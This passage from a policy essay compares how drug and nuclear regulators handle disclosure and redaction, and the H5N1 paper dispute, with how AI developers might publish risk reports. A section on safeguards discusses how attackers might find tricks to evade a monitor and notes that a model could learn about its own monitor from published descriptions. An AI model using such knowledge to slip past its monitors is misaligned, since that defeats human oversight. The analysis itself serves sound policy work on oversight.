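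The EU has just revised these periods. The Council of the EU's *'Pharma package'* (2025) describes eight years of data protection for a new medicine, followed by one more year in which generic copies can't be sold. Extensions can bring the total to 11 years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the reform enters into force on 23 December. The reform also lets generic manufacturers run studies before the original company's rights expire, so that they can start selling the day after. Because European law delays competition until a set date, it can protect the original company without keeping the trial evidence secret.

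AI training methods have no comparable protection. A competitor that reads about a better way to filter training data can use it in its next model, and no authority will stop it from selling that model. A patent would help little, because the developer would have to publish the method and then prove that a rival was using it inside the rival's own data centre. Developers therefore depend on secrecy, which they cannot restore once a method is disclosed.

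*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares AI with computer security, where companies also warned that openness would harm innovation. The field became more open anyway, and this does not appear to have crippled the industry. This is somewhat reassuring, but publishing a flaw in a product helps competitors much less than publishing how to make it.

A training method is more like a drug's manufacturing process than its trial results, and the EMA lets companies keep manufacturing details confidential. AI developers could likewise publish their test results and reasoning but show the training method only to reviewers. If a safety claim depends on the method, a law could require developers to publish it after a set delay, perhaps two years, when competitors will probably have found the same method or a better one.

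### Does anyone already hold the full file?

A drug company gives EMA its evidence because it can't sell the medicine otherwise. When EMA publishes a study report, it gives more people access to a file it has already examined.

Nuclear regulators have similar leverage. In *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains how it assesses a reactor design before anyone builds it. The company pays for the assessment and submits its safety and security cases, which typically cover 22 technical topics. ONR checks a sample of the details and can refuse to start the next stage if the company's documents aren't good enough. ONR and the company both publish detailed information, and the company invites public comments. The assessment is voluntary, but a company needs a licence and ONR's permission before it can start safety-related construction, so it has good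 reason to answer questions.

AI developers face much weaker demands. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice send safety reports to the AI Office, while California lets developers keep the full text to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with robust ways to check companies' safety claims independently. The state law that followed does not require any official to compare the published version with the full text.

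An AI law should therefore make developers deposit the full report with an authority before they publish the redacted one. Otherwise the two sides in a dispute about redactions can argue for years about material that only one of them can read, as happened in the diet-drug case. The authority would also need the power to ask follow-up questions, because a report contains only what its authors chose to include. Charging the developer for the work, as ONR does, would pay for the staff.

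### Does the evidence have a standard form?

Since 1995, the international guideline ICH E3 has specified what drug companies should put in each section of a clinical study report. For example, changes to the planned analysis have their own section, and so do deaths and other serious side effects. A reader who can't find one of these sections knows that something is missing. The trial protocol and the listings of individual patients' data also go in separate appendices, so EMA could decide once, for every drug, to publish one and not the other.

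The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a standard format in much the same way. Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, proposed a default for each subject in the commission's standard outline for safety reports, such as making meteorology and quality assurance public but withholding security programmes. Officials could then settle most disclosure questions in advance instead of arguing about every document. The commission has since revised the list in response to questions and suggestions, according to NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*.

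AI developers have no such outline for a whole safety argument, though STREAM provides one for tests of chemical and biological risks. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms and that the science of testing AI was still immature.

Standardising too much is risky. Hall and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They argue that publishing the measures behind an AI system can make them easier to game, and know of no good parallel in computer security. Drug trials don't have quite this problem either, because a developer can't train a medicine to do well on a published test, as it can with an AI model.

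A standard for AI should therefore specify the headings of a report but let developers choose their tests. Every report could have sections on the tests the developer ran, any changes to its plans, and the known failures of its safeguards, each with a default rule on what the developer may redact. Developers could still invent better tests, but readers could see if they had left out an awkward subject.

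### Are the details dangerous in themselves?

Some of the evidence in an AI risk report might help someone kill people. A published drug trial is unlikely to do that, though it might help a competitor or reveal a patient's private information. Biologists and nuclear regulators have also had to deal with information that is dangerous to publish.

#### The bird flu papers

By May 2012, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed 357 of the 604 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. In late 2011, two research groups funded by the US government submitted papers showing that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human transmission. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and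 Shea, 2012) describes the dispute that followed. The funding agency did not realise how sensitive the results were until the groups submitted the papers.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions but removing the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, the first time it had recommended this. It also urged the government to find a secure way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals *Nature* and *Science* would consider redacting the papers only if such a system existed.

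Setting up a system for limiting access to the details proved hard, because somebody would have had to store them, decide who qualified for access in every country, and penalise anyone who passed them on. Advisers to the World Health Organization also worried that countries supplying samples of the virus in return for a share in the benefits of research might stop doing so if they could not see the results.

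When the board met again in March 2012, officials said they were still looking for a workable system. By then the board had seen revised papers, new information about the virus and a classified security briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and backed publication of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers soon appeared without the redactions the board had first wanted.

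The lack of an access system was only one of several reasons for this reversal, and the board did not say how much each one counted. But without such a system, the board had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody, and about five months in the middle of a controversy was too little time to build one. Gottron and Shea thought enough federal money might solve the problem, since the government already vetted researchers who handled certain dangerous pathogens.

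Controlling access to sensitive details is easier for AI developers than it was in flu research. Flu researchers worldwide had a use for the missing methods, whereas only a few evaluators need to see hazardous test questions, and one company usually holds those questions. But the developer and the evaluators should agree on the rules for access before anyone runs the test.

The board later listed four features of flu research that might justify restricting it. They translate fairly well into questions about a passage in a risk report:

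| Feature of the research | Question about the passage |
|---|---|
| It creates a risk of substantial harm to people or animals | Could the passage help someone cause serious harm? |
| The harm could come soon | Could they do it with today's models and tools? |
| Countermeasures are missing or inadequate | Is it impossible to fix the weakness quickly? |
| Misuse would take little extra information and only readily available skills and materials | Could a reader act on it without much further work? |

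A model's correct answers about a difficult step in making a weapon might have all four features. Its average score on the same test would probably have none, so the developer could publish the score and restrict access to the answers. NSABB left open whether research must have all four features, and acknowledged that each requires judgement.

#### Nuclear safety reports

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had to decide how much of its public library could help terrorists. In 2004 the commission told its staff to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to them. That could describe almost any fact about a reactor, but the staff interpreted it narrowly, and NRC's *Withholding Criteria* notes that most information would continue to be released. These examples come from the guidance that Reyes submitted:

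| Public | Withheld |
|---|---|
| A general plan of the site | Drawings that show the location of equipment, doors and stairs |
| Analysis of whether a structure withstands high winds | Analysis of how an explosive charge would make it fail |
| Analysis of the accidents a plant must be able to handle | Studies of how an attack might affect its safety systems |
| Most inspection findings | Weaknesses that the operator has not yet corrected |

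Operators still work this way. In May 2025 the NRC released Constellation Energy Generation's *Final Safety Analysis Report (FSAR) 2025 (Redacted Version)* (2025) for one of its reactors. In Britain, the companies behind another reactor design published their security reports after removing classified parts, such as the official description of the threats a plant must withstand. UK HPR1000's *Security* explains the process. The regulator had assessed the security submissions.

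Nuclear operators can publish so much because safety and security are largely separate at a power plant. Thick walls and cooling systems prevent a release of radiation, while guards and alarms protect those barriers and systems. Describing how the cooling works reveals little about the guards. Reyes warns that engineering details may need more protection at facilities where the engineered barrier is also the main security feature.

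Many AI safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons, are themselves what an attacker has to defeat. A model may also learn about its own monitor if the developer's public description ends up in its training data, a problem that reactors don't have. The nuclear approach therefore works well for evidence about what a model can do or how it tends to behave, but poorly for evidence about filters and monitors.

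The NRC also withheld far too much about fire protection. Its 2004 guidance made incoming documents on the subject non-public until someone asked for them, although the staff expected most to be harmless. The documents did not appear in the public index, so people could not know what to request. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, learned of the practice from an NRC manager in 2014 and asked for the files. The commission released hundreds of them that October. Lochbaum (2014) reports in *Senseless Deprivation* that he had not found a single redaction. Before the release, the NRC had approved applications to change several plants' fire-protection requirements without the public being able to see them.

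Lochbaum was a critic of the commission, but the unredacted files support his complaint. An AI disclosure rule should make publication the default and require a list of everything a developer withholds, including whole documents.

#### Does hiding a safeguard make it safer?

Computer-security researchers have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", which means relying on secrecy about how a system works to protect it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object that secrecy gives the design's owner false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, which exist whether or not anyone publishes them.

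The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering a trick for evading a monitor. If the developer keeps the trick secret and takes a year to block it, there is about a 46% chance that attackers find it first (1 − 0.95¹²). If a publication deadline makes the developer block it within three months, the chance falls to about 14%.

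This argument assumes that the developer can fix the flaw. A software company can often correct one line of code, but a developer that trains its model to resist one trick may find that a slightly different wording still works. Nobody can patch knowledge of how to make a weapon. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security. Cryptographers can also design a system so that only the key must stay secret, then replace the key if it leaks. A monitor's blind spots are part of the monitor, so a developer can't replace them separately in the same way.

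Openness also works only if competent people examine what is published. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that public code is safer only when people study it and developers fix the flaws those people find. The failures at NEAR AI showed that volunteers can read the software and still miss the worst flaws.

A developer should therefore publish the general design of a safeguard and its measured error rate. It should publish the specific weaknesses it can fix after a deadline, and give details of the others to outside reviewers. The public report should still mention that those other weaknesses exist, since otherwise readers will think the safeguard is better than it is.

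### Can publication keep pace?

EMA's 120-day target for publishing study reports equals about 3% of the time in use for a drug that doctors prescribe for ten years. If an AI system is its developer's best model for only six months, the same delay takes up two-thirds of that period.

Nuclear assessment is even slower. ONR's indicative timetable totals four years, and the first design to complete the process took from 2007 to 2012. The result is valid for ten years. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a review finished.

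But ONR also avoids repeating work. It assesses a standard reactor design once, and when a company wants to build it somewhere, ONR looks mainly at what is specific to the site and what has changed. AI developers replace their models more completely than their monitoring systems and testing methods, so a reviewer could examine those systems and methods thoroughly once and check only the changes at each release. The developer would have to report even minor changes, including small improvements to the model's tools.

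The speed of AI development is also partly a choice. Hall and colleagues describe how security engineers came to accept slower development after products they had rushed out failed badly. Even without slowing down, a developer that used evidence to decide a model was safe to release would already have that evidence and could publish it on the day of release. A rule for AI should therefore require publication at release, not within a set number of days afterwards.

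### Would developers write less, or test less?

Disclosure rules can lead companies to produce less evidence. Citeline reported that a Janssen official advised drug companies to keep confidential matter out of their study reports. One official's advice doesn't show how many companies did this. EMA's figures don't settle the matter either, because the small number of proposed redactions could mean that the reports had contained few secrets to begin with or that companies had already taken them out.

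Nobody seems to have measured whether study reports became less informative after EMA's policy took effect in 2015. A researcher could compare one company's reports from before and after that date, counting how often they describe exploratory measurements or analytical methods. Any effect on the main results is probably modest, because ICH E3 requires them and EMA can ask about gaps. AI developers have more freedom to leave things out, since nobody has told them what a complete report contains.

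Skipping a test would be worse, because then even the developer would not know the result. Suppose a developer thinks a new test has a 20% chance of revealing a problem. Finding the problem early would save $20 million in later repairs, but publishing it would cost $50 million in lost sales. If the developer can keep the result private, running the test is worth $4 million on average (0.2 × 20). If it has to publish, the test loses $6 million on average (0.2 × (20 − 50)), so a developer that cares only about money would skip it.

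There is no direct evidence that AI developers have skipped tests for this reason. Anthropic's unflattering disclosures are mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't see which tests a company chose not to run. Drug trials offer little guidance, because a company can't get a new medicine approved without them. It could more easily drop optional measurements, such as the blood tests that might reveal a planned new use.

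Secrecy can also discourage useful work. The WHO's advisers feared that researchers would lose access to virus samples if the flu papers were restricted, and Reyes warned that strict controls on reactor information could make plants less safe if staff shared less of it with one another. These were also predictions rather than measured effects.

A disclosure rule can make skipping tests less attractive. If developers had to list a standard set of dangers in every risk report and state which ones they had not tested for, readers could treat a missing test as a warning. The rule could also give developers time to fix a problem before publishing the details, as long as they did not release the model in the meantime. In the example above, a fix that reduced the lost sales from $50 million to $10 million would again make the test worth running, even though the developer would still have to publish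 the result.
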